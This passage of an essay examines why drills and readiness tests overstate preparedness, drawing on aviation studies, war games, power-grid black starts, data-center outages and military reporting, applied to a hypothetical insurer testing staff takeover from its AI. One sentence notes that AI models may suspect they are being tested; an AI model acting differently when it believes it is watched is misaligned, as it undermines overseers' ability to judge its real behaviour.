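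In the familiar versions, the pilots responded appropriately and similarly. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. The sample is small, but the same pilots flew both versions, so differences in ability cannot explain the result.

A pilot who knows that a stall is coming only has to carry out the recovery. On an ordinary flight, the pilot must first notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. A predictable check doesn't test this, so a pilot can pass without being able to recognize a stall unprompted. A similar problem arises with AI models that suspect they are being tested.

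Less predictable practice seems to help. Dutch researchers later had 20 airline pilots practice engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. For ten of the pilots, an instructor announced each failure in advance and repeated it several times. The other ten practiced the same types of failure in a mixed order, and at the start of each pair of runs they knew only that something would go wrong. They generally took longer to identify the failures during practice. Both groups then faced a new combination of failures without warning. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of those with predictable practice.

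Anyone who had judged the two groups by their speed in practice would therefore have picked the wrong one. But the practice lasted only about half an hour and the surprise came soon afterwards, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit lasts. The researchers also found no significant difference between the groups when they introduced a different surprise, a faulty airspeed reading that neither group had practiced.

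### Scripts and restarts in Millennium Challenge

Organizers can also make a drill easier after it has begun. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US military war game that cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran it, reported that more than 13,500 service members took part at 25 locations. Real and simulated forces played out a war set in 2007 between Blue, which represented the United States, and Red, a hostile force in the Gulf. The main purpose was to assess a new fighting concept, "rapid decisive operations".

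Paul Van Riper, a Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the opposing force, and complained afterwards that the game was rigged. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), stayed secret until the Pentagon released part of it in 2024. It gives one side's account, by a commander with his own performance to defend, but it quotes the organizers' messages at length.

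The organizers removed some of the difficulty before the exercise began. They skipped the period in which Blue's first forces sailed to the Gulf, so Red could not attack them on the way. Red also could not start any significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because the organizers had too few staff to run the game around the clock.

Red then struck first, with missiles and aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years of surface warfare experience assessed the damage and concluded that Blue had lost major warships as well as amphibious ships, which carry landing troops. He later took one cruiser off his list because of a flaw in the simulation. The control group ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says the group based its number on the minimum Blue needed to continue.

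From July 29, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to Red's forces. The simulated air defenses had to be removed so that a real airborne operation could go ahead on schedule. In messages that day, the organizers told Red's units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. If the strikes did not destroy the air defenses, the organizers would turn them off. A week later, Blue's planners found that they could not gather enough strength to attack four defended islands, so the control group scripted a surrender on two of them.

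A good argument for such a restart is that thousands of people would have lost most of their practice if the game had ended with the missile attack. But the organizers could have recorded the first result as the test and treated everything after the restart as training. Instead, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the game "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", even though its final report acknowledged that the script had ensured a Blue victory. Under the command's analysis plan, which Van Riper quotes, the experiment would succeed if it validated, refined, modified or revised the concept, but apparently not if it rejected the concept.

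The same thing could happen at the insurer on a much smaller scale. Suppose the fifteen regular handlers run a drill without the AI, and claims arrive evenly through the day. By lunchtime, 1,000 claims have come in and the handlers have decided 300. The organizers switch the AI back on to clear the other 700, so the staff start the afternoon with an empty queue. This protects the claimants, but if the organizers report only that staff "completed the day", they leave out the most important result, which is that the handlers could not keep up without the AI.

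### The case for announcing a drill

Many trainers would object that announced, scripted drills are a good way to learn, and some evidence supports this. The pilots in Casner's study did well in the familiar versions of the emergencies, which suggests that predictable practice had taught them the procedures. After Indian Point's news center opened late in the February 2000 alert, the operator wrote detailed procedures, trained the staff and ran seven drills by August, making changes in response to criticism. Such repetition is a sensible way to fix a known weakness and does not depend on surprise.

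Surprise can also hurt people. Guards at a weapons plant carry loaded guns, so someone could die if they mistook a mock attack for a real one. In US schools, even the active-shooter drills that children expect may be harmful. ElSherief and colleagues (2021) compared social media posts from 114 school communities before and after such drills, and found that signs of anxiety, stress and depression rose by 39 to 42 percent. The study does not show how much worse unannounced drills are, but it seems very likely that a child who believes the gunman is real suffers more.

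These are strong reasons to announce training, but weaker reasons to reveal everything about a test. Most of the harm from surprise comes from people thinking the danger is real, which organizers can prevent by saying at once that the event is a drill. They can still keep its date and content secret until then, which is what makes the test informative. The pilots in both experiments knew they were in a simulator, and the unexpected failures still exposed weaknesses that predictable ones had not. The Dutch result also suggests that announced practice teaches less than it appears to, so even trainers have a reason to use some surprise.

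Some tests will still be too dangerous to run without preparation. The NRC's treatment of the diesel engine is a good model for these, because it “limits” preparation to what safety requires and records what that preparation removed from the test. The insurer could tell its staff in January that a drill will take place before June, pick the day at random and announce it that morning. Handlers would have a stressful day at worst, but a claimant with an urgent claim could suffer more. The organizers might therefore let the AI decide urgent claims, as long as they report that the staff did not handle them.

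## Why tested parts fail as a whole

Even an unannounced drill with an honest script can mislead if it covers only one piece of the fallback. Suppose the insurer's managers decide that a whole day without the AI is too risky, so they test the takeover one step at a time. The takeover has ten steps. Somebody notices that the AI is making bad decisions, and a manager orders the withdrawal. The control stops the system, and the queue sends its claims to people. The handlers get the message, log in, find the files and apply the current rules. The payment system accepts their decisions, and the letters go out. Over a year the managers test all ten steps, and each one passes.

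Suppose each step works 95 percent of the time, and a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. Two steps then both work about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), three all work about 86 percent of the time, and ten about 60 percent. Engineers call a system in which every step must work a series system. If it has *n* independent steps, each of which works with probability *p*, the whole works with probability *p*ⁿ.

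| Each step works | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% of the time | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% of the time | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

For the ten-step takeover to work 95 percent of the time, each step would have to work about 99.5 percent of the time. A single test can hardly distinguish such a step from one that works 95 percent of the time, since both will usually pass. When a step fails its test, somebody fixes the immediate problem and tries again. All ten steps can therefore pass their tests even if the whole takeover would fail four times in ten.

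Real steps are rarely independent, but in a series this can help. If the steps tend to fail on the same days, there are more days on which nothing fails. The whole takeover works 95 percent of the time if the failures overlap completely, and only half the time if no two ever coincide. Failing together makes backups less useful, because a backup helps only if it works when something else has failed.

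### Backups that fail together

The insurer might keep two other AI systems in reserve, from different suppliers, each unavailable in 10 percent of emergencies. If they fail independently, both are unavailable in 1 percent of emergencies (10 percent of 10 percent). But if both run in the same data center, and it is down in 5 percent of emergencies, both are unavailable in at least 5 percent. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several safeguards that the insurer had counted as independent.

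The effect is easiest to see over 1,000 emergencies. In 50 of them the data center is down and neither backup works. Each backup fails 100 times in all, so it must fail another 50 times in the remaining 950 emergencies, a rate of about 5.3 percent. If those other failures are independent, they coincide in 5.3 percent of 5.3 percent of the 950, which is between two and three emergencies. In total, the insurer loses both backups about 53 times in 1,000:

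0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)² ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 percent.

This figure is more than five times the one for independent backups. A third backup in the same data center would lower it only to about 5.0 percent.

Testing the backups separately would make the insurer even more confident. If staff test them only on days when the data center is running, each fails about 5.3 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that both will be unavailable in 0.3 percent of emergencies, but the true figure is nearly 20 times higher. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

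GitLab, which hosts software projects, had four procedures that could each have produced a copy of its database. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why almost none of them helped.

On the evening of January 31, 2017, a standby database server fell behind the main one. An engineer emptied the standby to receive a fresh copy, but the copying didn't start. While trying to fix this, an engineer deleted the main database's files, believing they were the standby's. The engineer stopped within a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone.

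The team then looked for the daily backup and found an empty storage folder. The backup program was made for an older version of the database and had been stopping with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. Another service could have taken snapshots of the database servers' disks, but GitLab had not switched it on for those servers because it assumed the other backups were sufficient.

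The remaining procedure made daily snapshots for a test environment and was not meant for disaster recovery. An engineer happened to have taken an extra snapshot for unrelated work about six hours before the deletion. GitLab recovered from that snapshot and lost six hours of changes, including an estimated 5,000 projects and 700 new user accounts. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of changes.

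Nobody was responsible for testing the backups, so this was not a false pass. But it shows how backups can depend on each other in ways you can't see by counting four of them. The repair that emptied the standby also led to the deletion of the main database. GitLab had left one backup off because it trusted others, so a hidden fault in the daily backup removed two protections. A diagram of the equipment would not have shown that second dependency.

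### Restarting a power grid

Most large power plants need electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators must therefore restart the grid with generators that need no outside electricity, which is called a *black start*. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, examined black-start preparations in *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023).

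A black start is a series system, so it fails if any step fails. First, the black-start generator has to start, for instance with power from a battery or a diesel engine. Operators then isolate a stretch of the grid, called a cranking path, and send power along it to a larger plant, which uses it to start its own equipment. The two plants now form an electrical island. Operators connect customers to it in small blocks, because each new block disturbs the required balance between generation and consumption. Later they start more plants and join the islands.

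The islands are fragile because few generators are running to absorb a disturbance. FERC and NERC warn that an ordinary disturbance could disconnect the generators and force operators to start over. A plant can therefore start perfectly but fail to keep an island stable, which is harder.

Under the North American standard, EOP-005-3, each black-start generator must be tested at least once every three years. The test must show that the generator can start without support from the grid and energize a bus, the conductor that connects it to the network. If the bus cannot be energized during the test, the tester can confirm the ability another way, such as by checking that the circuit breaker's controls respond. Grid operators must also verify that the whole restoration plan would work, but they may do this with computer simulations.

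No operator can black out Texas for practice, so the generator test covers only the early steps of the restart sequence, and the rest is simulated. The simulation is reliable only if its assumptions are sound. The Texas grid operator's simulations confirmed that it had bought enough black-start service. According to a footnote in FERC and NERC's study, those simulations assumed that natural gas would keep flowing to the black-start generators and the next plants in line, even during a blackout.

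### Texas in February 2021

Winter Storm Uri had already shown why that assumption matters. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants and gas supplies across Texas, and the grid operator cut off customers to prevent a total collapse. All 28 black-start generators used natural gas as their main fuel. At some point in the storm, 82 percent of them had an outage, produced less power than normal or failed to start. Freezing equipment affected 18 percent, and fuel limitations affected 39 percent. These figures are from the official report, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), as given in the news story *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*.

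Another news investigation, *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid*, counted by plant and found that black-start generators failed at six of the 13 plants under contract. One was a gas generator at the W.A. Parish plant near Houston. The plant's owner was receiving more than $1.5 million over two years to keep it ready, but it shut down during the storm's most dangerous hours, when the grid nearly collapsed.

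The grid did not collapse, so nobody had to attempt a black start. The 82 percent figure also includes generators that only produced less power for a while, some of which could probably have helped with a restart, so it does not mean that a black start had only an 18 percent chance of success. But it does mean that 23 of the 28 generators had trouble, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if each generator had a 50 percent chance of trouble during the storm, independent of the others, 23 or more would have had trouble in only about one in 2,200 storms.

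More likely, the cold raised the risk of failure for all the generators at once, and the same cold had brought the grid to the point where it might need them. A test in mild weather leaves out this common cause. A plan that counts 28 generators can also look much safer than it is if they depend on the same gas supply.

Some of the Texas generators could burn backup oil stored on site, but FERC and NERC found in their 2023 study that using backup fuel can depend on other supplies. One participating company reported that its black-start generator could need outside electricity to start on the backup fuel, and could have to run on gas before switching to oil. Such a generator might pass separate tests of starting on gas and switching to oil while the grid was up, yet be unable to do either in a blackout without gas.

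Power plants also need gas more broadly, and much of the equipment that processes and moves gas needs electricity. FERC and NERC therefore recommended a joint restoration plan for the two industries, and tests in which generators start entirely on their backup fuel. The grid operator planned to require that, from 2024, generators store enough fuel for 72 hours at full output, although it could exempt generators if too few met the requirement. Some owners said that a generator running on oil commonly burns it faster than trucks can replace it, so it can run out even if it starts with a full tank.

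### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. Both countries had to restart their grids from a blackout, which Texas had narrowly avoided. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two people from unaffected operators in Austria and Hungary. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

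Spain and Portugal had automatic systems that disconnect customers when generation falls short. According to the briefing slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), these systems activated but couldn't stop the blackout, because its cause was excessive voltage. As plants disconnected to protect themselves, voltages rose further, and more plants disconnected. A Spanish government investigation suggested in June 2025 that disconnecting customers could have raised voltages further by taking more load off the lines. The systems would still have passed a test that checked only whether they activated on command.

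Operators then rebuilt the grid using black starts inside Spain and Portugal and power from France and Morocco. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, lists failed attempts to build islands in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Those regions had to wait for power from neighboring zones.

The Spanish government's investigators found consistent evidence that several plants required to black-start could not do so stably. They joined the grid only once voltage had arrived from outside, usually from an island connected to another country. The public report doesn't name these plants, so readers cannot compare their performance with earlier test results or tell whether they had passed easy tests or had known problems.

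Other failures occurred between the parts. The grid operators' own telephone systems kept working, but voice links failed at some of the distribution companies and generators they had to coordinate with. Solar and wind generation that operators could not control made some islands unstable. Several distribution companies could not operate substations remotely, even after voltage had returned and they had permission to reconnect customers, so they had to send crews by road.

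Despite all this, the restoration was fast for an outage of this size. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back by 0:22 the next morning, and Spain's by about 4:00. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* says observers considered the recovery a masterstroke, and the Spanish government's report also praises its speed. This is reasonable evidence that the plan as a whole was stronger than some of its parts, mainly because it could draw on power from France and Morocco, which the fault had not blacked out. A blackout that also covered France would have been a much harsher test of the black-start plants.

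The panel recommended mandatory black-start tests every three years under realistic conditions, including island operation, different generator settings and real loads such as pumps or batteries. It also wanted grid operators, distribution companies and major grid users to train together, and key organizations to have at least 24 hours of voice communication independent of the public networks. The government's investigators proposed penalties for companies that do not meet their obligations in a restoration. Penalties might make plants take the obligation more seriously, but it would take a good test to find out before the next blackout which plants could meet it.

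### Recovery tools that need the failed system

The Texas generator that needs grid electricity to start on its backup fuel has a *circular dependence*, meaning it can't recover without the system that is down. Tests of individual parts are particularly bad at finding this fault because the rest of the system is usually running during the test.

Facebook had the same problem on October 4, 2021. Santosh Janardhan, then its vice president for infrastructure, published an account the next day. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command meant to assess the capacity of the network connecting Facebook's data centers, but it disconnected all of them. An automatic check should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug.

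A second safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's domain name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, withdraw from the internet if they can't reach the data centers. This makes sense when one location has a bad connection, since users can go to another. This time every location had lost its connection, so all the servers withdrew at once.

Facebook's services were offline for about six hours. Many of the engineers' usual tools for fixing an outage stopped working because they relied on the same domain names. The separate network for remote access was down too, so Facebook had to send engineers to the data centers, where physical security designed to keep intruders out slowed them down.

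For years, Facebook had run "storm" exercises in which engineers switched off a service, a data center or an entire region. But Janardhan acknowledged that they had never simulated the loss of the whole connecting network. Even a regional drill tests only part of the system, because the rest of Facebook, including the domain names and the tools, remains available to help with the recovery.

A battery fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon caused a similar failure on September 26, 2025. The interior ministry initially counted 647 systems down, only 96 of which were in the area that burned. Operators had shut down the others to keep them from overheating. Because the center's cooling was shared, a fire in one room took the whole center offline.

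The ministry raised its count to 709 almost two weeks later, after staff had recovered the center's own management system. That system held the full list of what the center ran, so officials had been planning the recovery without it. By then they had restored little more than a quarter of the systems.

The fire also destroyed a storage service with 858 terabytes of civil servants' files. It had no backup elsewhere, and officials said it had been too large to copy. In 2022, after a fire at a private data center disabled many of the country's online services, the head of the agency that runs the Daejeon center had said the center could recover from such a disaster within three hours. That may have been true of individual systems with a live copy at another site, but it was far from true of the center as a whole.

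The insurer could look for circular dependence by asking what each step of its takeover needs and whether that would still be available without the AI. Handlers might find files through a search tool from the AI's supplier, or read the takeover procedure on a platform that the same outage would disable. Some of these connections are easy to miss in a meeting, but cutting off the supplier's services during a test would expose them quickly.

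### Steps that work until the load arrives

A part can also work in isolation but fail under the load of a real recovery. Spanish distribution companies initially reconnected customers in steps of only 25 or 50 megawatts, according to *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, an account by Endesa, one of the country's large utilities. By 2 p.m., about an hour and a half after the collapse, 1 percent of customers had power again. Reconnecting customers faster would have risked overloading the electrical islands. A generator test with no customers attached therefore gives little indication of how long people would wait for power.

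GitLab's recovery was slow because its test environment used cheap disks with a low speed limit, and copying the database back took around 18 hours. A practice run with a small sample of data would have succeeded and probably not revealed the delay. Likewise, a handler on the claims desk can decide one file correctly while 1,400 others join the backlog.

Facebook's drills did help engineers manage load during the recovery. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring every service at once could have overloaded electrical equipment and caused new crashes. Janardhan credited the storm exercises with teaching engineers to bring services back gradually, and there were no further systemwide failures. Those exercises had missed the circular dependence, but they had tested recovery under a realistic load.

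### What tests of parts can establish

Testing parts separately is still useful. These tests take few enough resources to repeat often, and a failure usually does little harm. An *end-to-end test*, which covers the whole service under real load, can cause the outage that the fallback is supposed to handle. Its results can also be hard to interpret. If the insurer's whole takeover fails, the cause could be in any of ten steps, and an early failure can hide later ones. Testing the steps separately shows where to start looking.

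GitLab now relies heavily on such tests. According to its current disaster recovery policy, it automatically restores its application databases every day and runs queries on the result. It does the same every hour with a randomly selected disk of stored code. A daily test would very likely have revealed the empty backup folder in 2017. GitLab also holds mock disasters every quarter and measures how long recovery takes, which checking the data alone would not show.

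If handlers can log in without the AI only 70 percent of the time, the takeover can work at most 70 percent of the time. But ten passes on separate steps are not enough to show that the takeover would work. The insurer would also need to know how reliable each step is, which failures share a cause, whether any step needs the AI or its supplier, and how much load the steps can handle together.

The insurer can learn much of this without switching the AI off for every claimant. FERC and NERC found that Texas companies that did more testing and restoration training than the rules required used the results to improve their plans. A grid operator can start one generator, energize the path to the next plant and use that power to start it, which tests several steps together while the rest of the grid stays up. Similarly, the insurer could have handlers take 50 real claims from the queue to the final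 payment with the AI and all its supplier's services disconnected from their part of the desk. If they succeeded, the insurer would know that the steps work together for 50 claims, but it would have no evidence that the handlers could process 2,000.

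## How a drill's result becomes a certificate of readiness

Suppose the insurer runs the drill properly. It switches the AI off on a random ordinary day, and the fifteen regular handlers decide 600 of the 2,000 claims that come in. This result correctly shows that the staff cannot take over. But the board and the regulator, who did not see the drill, will read a report that several people with different interests have written, edited and approved.

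### Choosing what counts as success

An evaluator might give equal weight to five objectives. The desk scores 100 percent on three of them because the handlers get the message, the control stops the AI, and the queue sends the claims to people. The handlers get 98 percent of their decisions right, but they decide only 30 percent of the day's claims, leaving 1,400 undecided. The average score is 85.6 percent, so the desk is rated "ready" if the pass mark is 80 percent. The high scores for the control and queue offset the low score for claims decided, although a claimant needs all five things at once. If the evaluator reported the lowest score instead of the average, the result would be 30 percent.

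Rating scales can have a similar effect. FEMA's exercise doctrine gives evaluators four ratings for a task: performed without challenges, performed with some challenges, performed with major challenges, and unable to be performed. A team that gets any of the first three has achieved its objective, so the result depends heavily on how someone worded the objective months earlier. If the objective was "activate the manual claims process", the handlers achieved it by nine in the morning and the backlog is at worst a major challenge, but if it was "decide the day's claims", they failed.

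Evaluators have often helped build the exercise they evaluate. *Twenty Challenges in Incident Planning* (Karagiannis and Synolakis, 2017) draws on 50 disaster exercises in Greece, France and Malta. After each one, the main participants met for between 30 minutes and two hours to discuss how they had done. Karagiannis, Synolakis or both had helped design, run and evaluate each exercise, and they still identified twenty weak points in how emergency managers plan, so insiders are not always lenient. But someone who wrote the scenario is badly placed to notice that it was too easy.

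### From the evaluator's notes to a signature

Under FEMA's doctrine, the participating organizations review the draft report and try to agree on its findings and on what to fix. This is sensible, since evaluators make mistakes and people are more likely to fix a problem they accept. It also gives the tested organization a say in the wording. At the insurer, the result might travel like this:

| Document | Writer | Account of the drill |
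|---|---|---|
| Notes | Evaluator | 600 of 2,000 claims decided, 1,400 left over |
| Draft report | Evaluator | Staff could not keep up with incoming claims |
| Agreed report | Evaluator and head of claims | Staff followed the procedure well; capacity is an area for improvement |
| Board summary | Risk department | Manual fallback exercised; one action open |
| Return to the regulator | Compliance officer | Fallback exercised in the past 12 months: yes |

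All five accounts are true. The compliance officer who signs the last one may never have seen the number 600. The "one action open" is to find another 35 claims handlers. Without them the insurer has no fallback, but it still submits the return. The judges at Shoreham, by contrast, ruled that the plant could not have its full-power license until LILCO had fixed its plan.

### Why a pass suits almost everyone

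*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) gives an unusually frank account of how false reports of readiness arise in the US Army. It describes discussions with scores of officers about the reports they send to their superiors. Wong and Gerras are retired Army officers who teach or do research at the US Army War College.

An earlier study at the college counted 297 days of mandatory training for company commanders to fit into 256 available days, so even a commander who wasted no time could complete only about 86 percent of it. In 2012, the Army's inspectors visited 16 locations where units were in the cycle that prepares them to deploy, and found none where companies could complete all the required training and administrative tasks.

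Officers often reported full compliance anyway. One captain described how a squad of nine would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another, who called the reporting "just filling a box on a slide", reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he believed they would all break down if anyone told him to move them the next day.

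The recipients generally knew the reports were unreliable. Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed the data, and one admitted sending in inaccurate figures before moving to headquarters. The reports may therefore deceive fewer people within the Army than one would expect. But the Army also uses the figures to help answer questions from Congress, whose members may not know how much to discount them.

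These conversations were not a representative survey, so they can't show how common false reporting is. Many of the examples also concern paperwork that the officers considered pointless. Several officers said they were careful with reports that mattered, such as a request to evacuate a casualty. Wong and Gerras reply that each officer has a different view of which reports matter. This suggests that a drill report is more trustworthy if the people writing it expect somebody to use it.

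The tested unit has the most obvious reason to want a pass. By the War College's count, an honest commander could report about 85 percent at best. One officer explained that a commander who truthfully reports 85 percent looks like a failure, because all the other commanders have reported 100.

The unit's superiors may not want to hear the truth either. If the head of claims reports that 15 people cannot do the work of 50, her superiors have to pay for more staff, reduce the AI's role or take responsibility for the risk themselves. If she reports a pass, they can say later that nobody told them. Wong and Gerras make a similar point about senior Army leaders, who avoid deciding which requirements to drop and so have "plausible deniability" if something goes wrong.

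Evaluators sometimes grade their own work. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American commanders rated the readiness of the local forces they were helping. A colonel said the ratings fell to red when a new American unit arrived and rose to green as it prepared to leave. A low first rating made sense for the new commander because it left room for improvement, so the incentive is not always to pass people. An outside consultant who hopes for another contract next year has a simpler reason to grade generously.

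A regulator who rejects the insurer's fallback has to follow up, for example by ordering the insurer to hire staff or stop using its AI, and may have to defend the order in court. The regulator may also have accepted the same fallback last year, and accepting it again has no consequences until there is an emergency.

A pass usually benefits everyone involved immediately, while the harm from a false pass comes later and may fall on somebody else. But a head of claims who has been asking for more staff might welcome a failed drill, and regulators have a reason to avoid a false pass because they fear blame after a disaster. It is hard to measure how often any of these incentives change a result.

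### Expired certificates in the US Navy

US Navy crews need certifications in areas such as seamanship and air warfare, and these expire. In the summer of 2017, two destroyers based in Japan, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. That September, Pendleton (2017) presented GAO's figures to the Senate in *Navy Readiness*. In June, 37 percent of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, compared with 7 percent in January 2015. More than two thirds of the expired certifications, or about a quarter of the total, were at least five months out of date.

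The ships' schedules explain much of this. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States were supposed to spend 26 percent of their time training. Those based in Japan had no time set aside for training, and their crews trained whenever they could.

Unlike the Army's training reports, these records showed the problem. The Navy sent the ships to sea anyway, using waivers called risk assessment and mitigation plans. Each ship's captain was supposed to explain the risks of operating without a certification and how the crew would reduce them. According to Military Times' *US Navy worked around its own standards to keep ships underway* (2017), the waivers allowed the local squadron, fleet trainers and commanders in the United States to keep ships on patrol.

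The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) found that nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one expired certification and a waiver for it. The reason given for the waiver was almost always a lack of training time, and the proposed remedy was to reschedule the training. The reviewers concluded that the process had become an "administrative acknowledgement" that a certification had expired, with no real assessment of the danger. No independent organization oversaw certification. The average cruiser or destroyer in the fleet spent 162 days at sea in 2016, up from 116 the year before.

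Individual qualifications were unreliable too. Three sailors on the McCain's bridge were on loan from another ship. The watch list showed two of them as qualified from the day they came aboard, although they had done nothing to requalify. Shortly before the collision, the bridge crew accidentally transferred steering control to another console and thought the steering had failed. The reviewers named poor proficiency with the steering controls as one of the main causes of the collision.

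An expired certification does not prove that a crew is incompetent, as Admiral William Moran, then the Navy's second-highest officer, said in testimony reported by Federal News Network. Officials added that the group certifying the crews was short of staff. The figures also do not show that expired certifications caused the collisions, but they were a clear warning, and the waivers let commanders carry on without acting on it.

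GAO recommended better schedules in May 2015. The Department of Defense agreed and reported that it had developed them, but in August 2017 the new schedules for cruisers and destroyers in Japan were still under review. After the collisions, the Navy canceled all the waivers that October, according to the U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019). It also introduced a two-day assessment that, according to the U.S. 7th Fleet, began with a check of staffing, qualifications and equipment. A ship that failed this check could not go to sea.

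### Exercise Cygnus: a clear failure that reassured a minister

A drill sometimes reassures officials even when its evaluators clearly report a weakness. In October 2016, more than 950 people from across the British government, the health service and local agencies spent three days responding to an imaginary flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. In the scenario, the pandemic affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The official report concluded that the UK's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

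The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) traces what happened to that sentence. When a committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, nobody mentioned the sentence. The committee did ask for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials set up in March. By August, a senior official was warning that the program lacked resources. In April 2018, two ministers wrote that "a lot has been achieved" and promised another update in early 2019, a year after the original deadline for finishing the work. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the committee of ministers never met again.

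Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him that "everything was in hand because there was a structure". The insurer's board could make the same mistake by reading "one action open" as progress when the fault is still there.

Few outsiders could object. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and councils, had taken part. The association that represents local councils obtained the report only in 2020, after another organization went to court.

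Fixing everything Cygnus found would not have prepared the UK for Covid-19. The exercise began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic, so nobody practiced stopping the disease spreading, and no exercise in any of the four nations had covered mass testing or lockdowns. But Cygnus did show that hospitals and social care could not expand enough to cope, which would have mattered in either pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves". The inquiry wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Each government would have to set out its findings within three months and follow up with an action plan.

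### Exercise Winchester Accord: explaining a failure away

In May 2016, the emergency services in Manchester practiced for a terrorist attack in an exercise called Winchester Accord. The police force duty officer, who had to coordinate the first response, became overwhelmed. A fire service manager later testified that the fire and ambulance services had been waiting for a call from the police, according to Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*. The chairman of the Manchester Arena Inquiry described the exercise as "quite a disaster".

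The police used the exercise to find out whether the duty officer could work from headquarters instead of the usual control room. The officer was overwhelmed, but the police did not conclude that the same would happen in the control room. They had some reason not to, because an unfamiliar room could make the job harder. They could have tested that explanation by repeating the exercise from the control room.

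A year later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The inquiry found that the key police commander was overwhelmed and that communication between the three emergency services was "non-existent", BBC News reported. The fire service did not arrive when it could have helped most, according to Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*. The police had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the attack.

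Every exercise is artificial in some way, so organizations can always find an excuse for a bad result. They rarely question a good result on the same grounds. An insurer that blames a backlog in a drill on an unusually busy day should also check whether it passed last year's drill on an unusually quiet one.

### What researchers know about evaluation

In *Improving disaster response evaluations*, Beerens (2021) reviewed the scientific literature and Dutch practice and found few studies of how to evaluate disaster exercises. Most evaluation documents did not justify their methods, and it was often unclear how evaluators had drawn their conclusions from their observations. Organizations rarely made full use of the results, and some people saw evaluation as paper-pushing.

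Hospital exercises show the same weaknesses. In *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022) screened 6,883 titles and found 22 studies that met their criteria. None was a randomized trial. The findings came mostly from participants' self-reports, and there was no standard way to measure performance. Only 13 of the 22 studies mentioned any action a hospital had taken or planned as a result. Hospitals may have acted without publishing it, but Ledbury and colleagues suspect that many treat holding the exercise as the goal.

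Researchers often measure participants' confidence, probably because questionnaires are cheap and mass-casualty events are rare. Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues (2010) found in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* that exercises increased participants' confidence in their legal and operational authority, and called for reliable measures of performance. After the Manchester bombing, hospital staff credited a recent exercise for their confidence. Ledbury and colleagues say it remains unclear whether staff who had taken part performed better than those who had not.

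Staff can also become more confident and more familiar with an emergency plan without gaining much practical knowledge. Heidelberg University Hospital held a large exercise with about 140 staff in November 2023. *Impact of a full-scale mass casualty exercise on hospital staff*, by von der Forst, Germann and colleagues, compares 669 survey responses from before and after it. Among staff who had never taken part in an exercise, average familiarity with the emergency plan rose from 0.36 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their knowledge of practical matters, such as where to find materials, started at 0.18 and barely changed. Staff who took part in the 2023 exercise scored far higher on everything, but these were self-ratings, and the researchers caution that the exercise may not explain the improvements.

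### The Global Health Security Index

Readiness scores are easier to check when many organizations face the same emergency, as whole countries did with Covid-19. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and handle epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the UK second with 77.9. The average was about 40, and the Index's makers stressed that no country was fully prepared. But at a press conference in February 2020, President Trump held up the ranking as evidence that the United States was ready.

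Both countries went on to have more deaths per person than many countries with lower scores. Early studies found that the Index did not predict how well countries would do. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* compared 177 countries, adjusting for factors such as age, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries whose people trusted their government and each other did have fewer infections.

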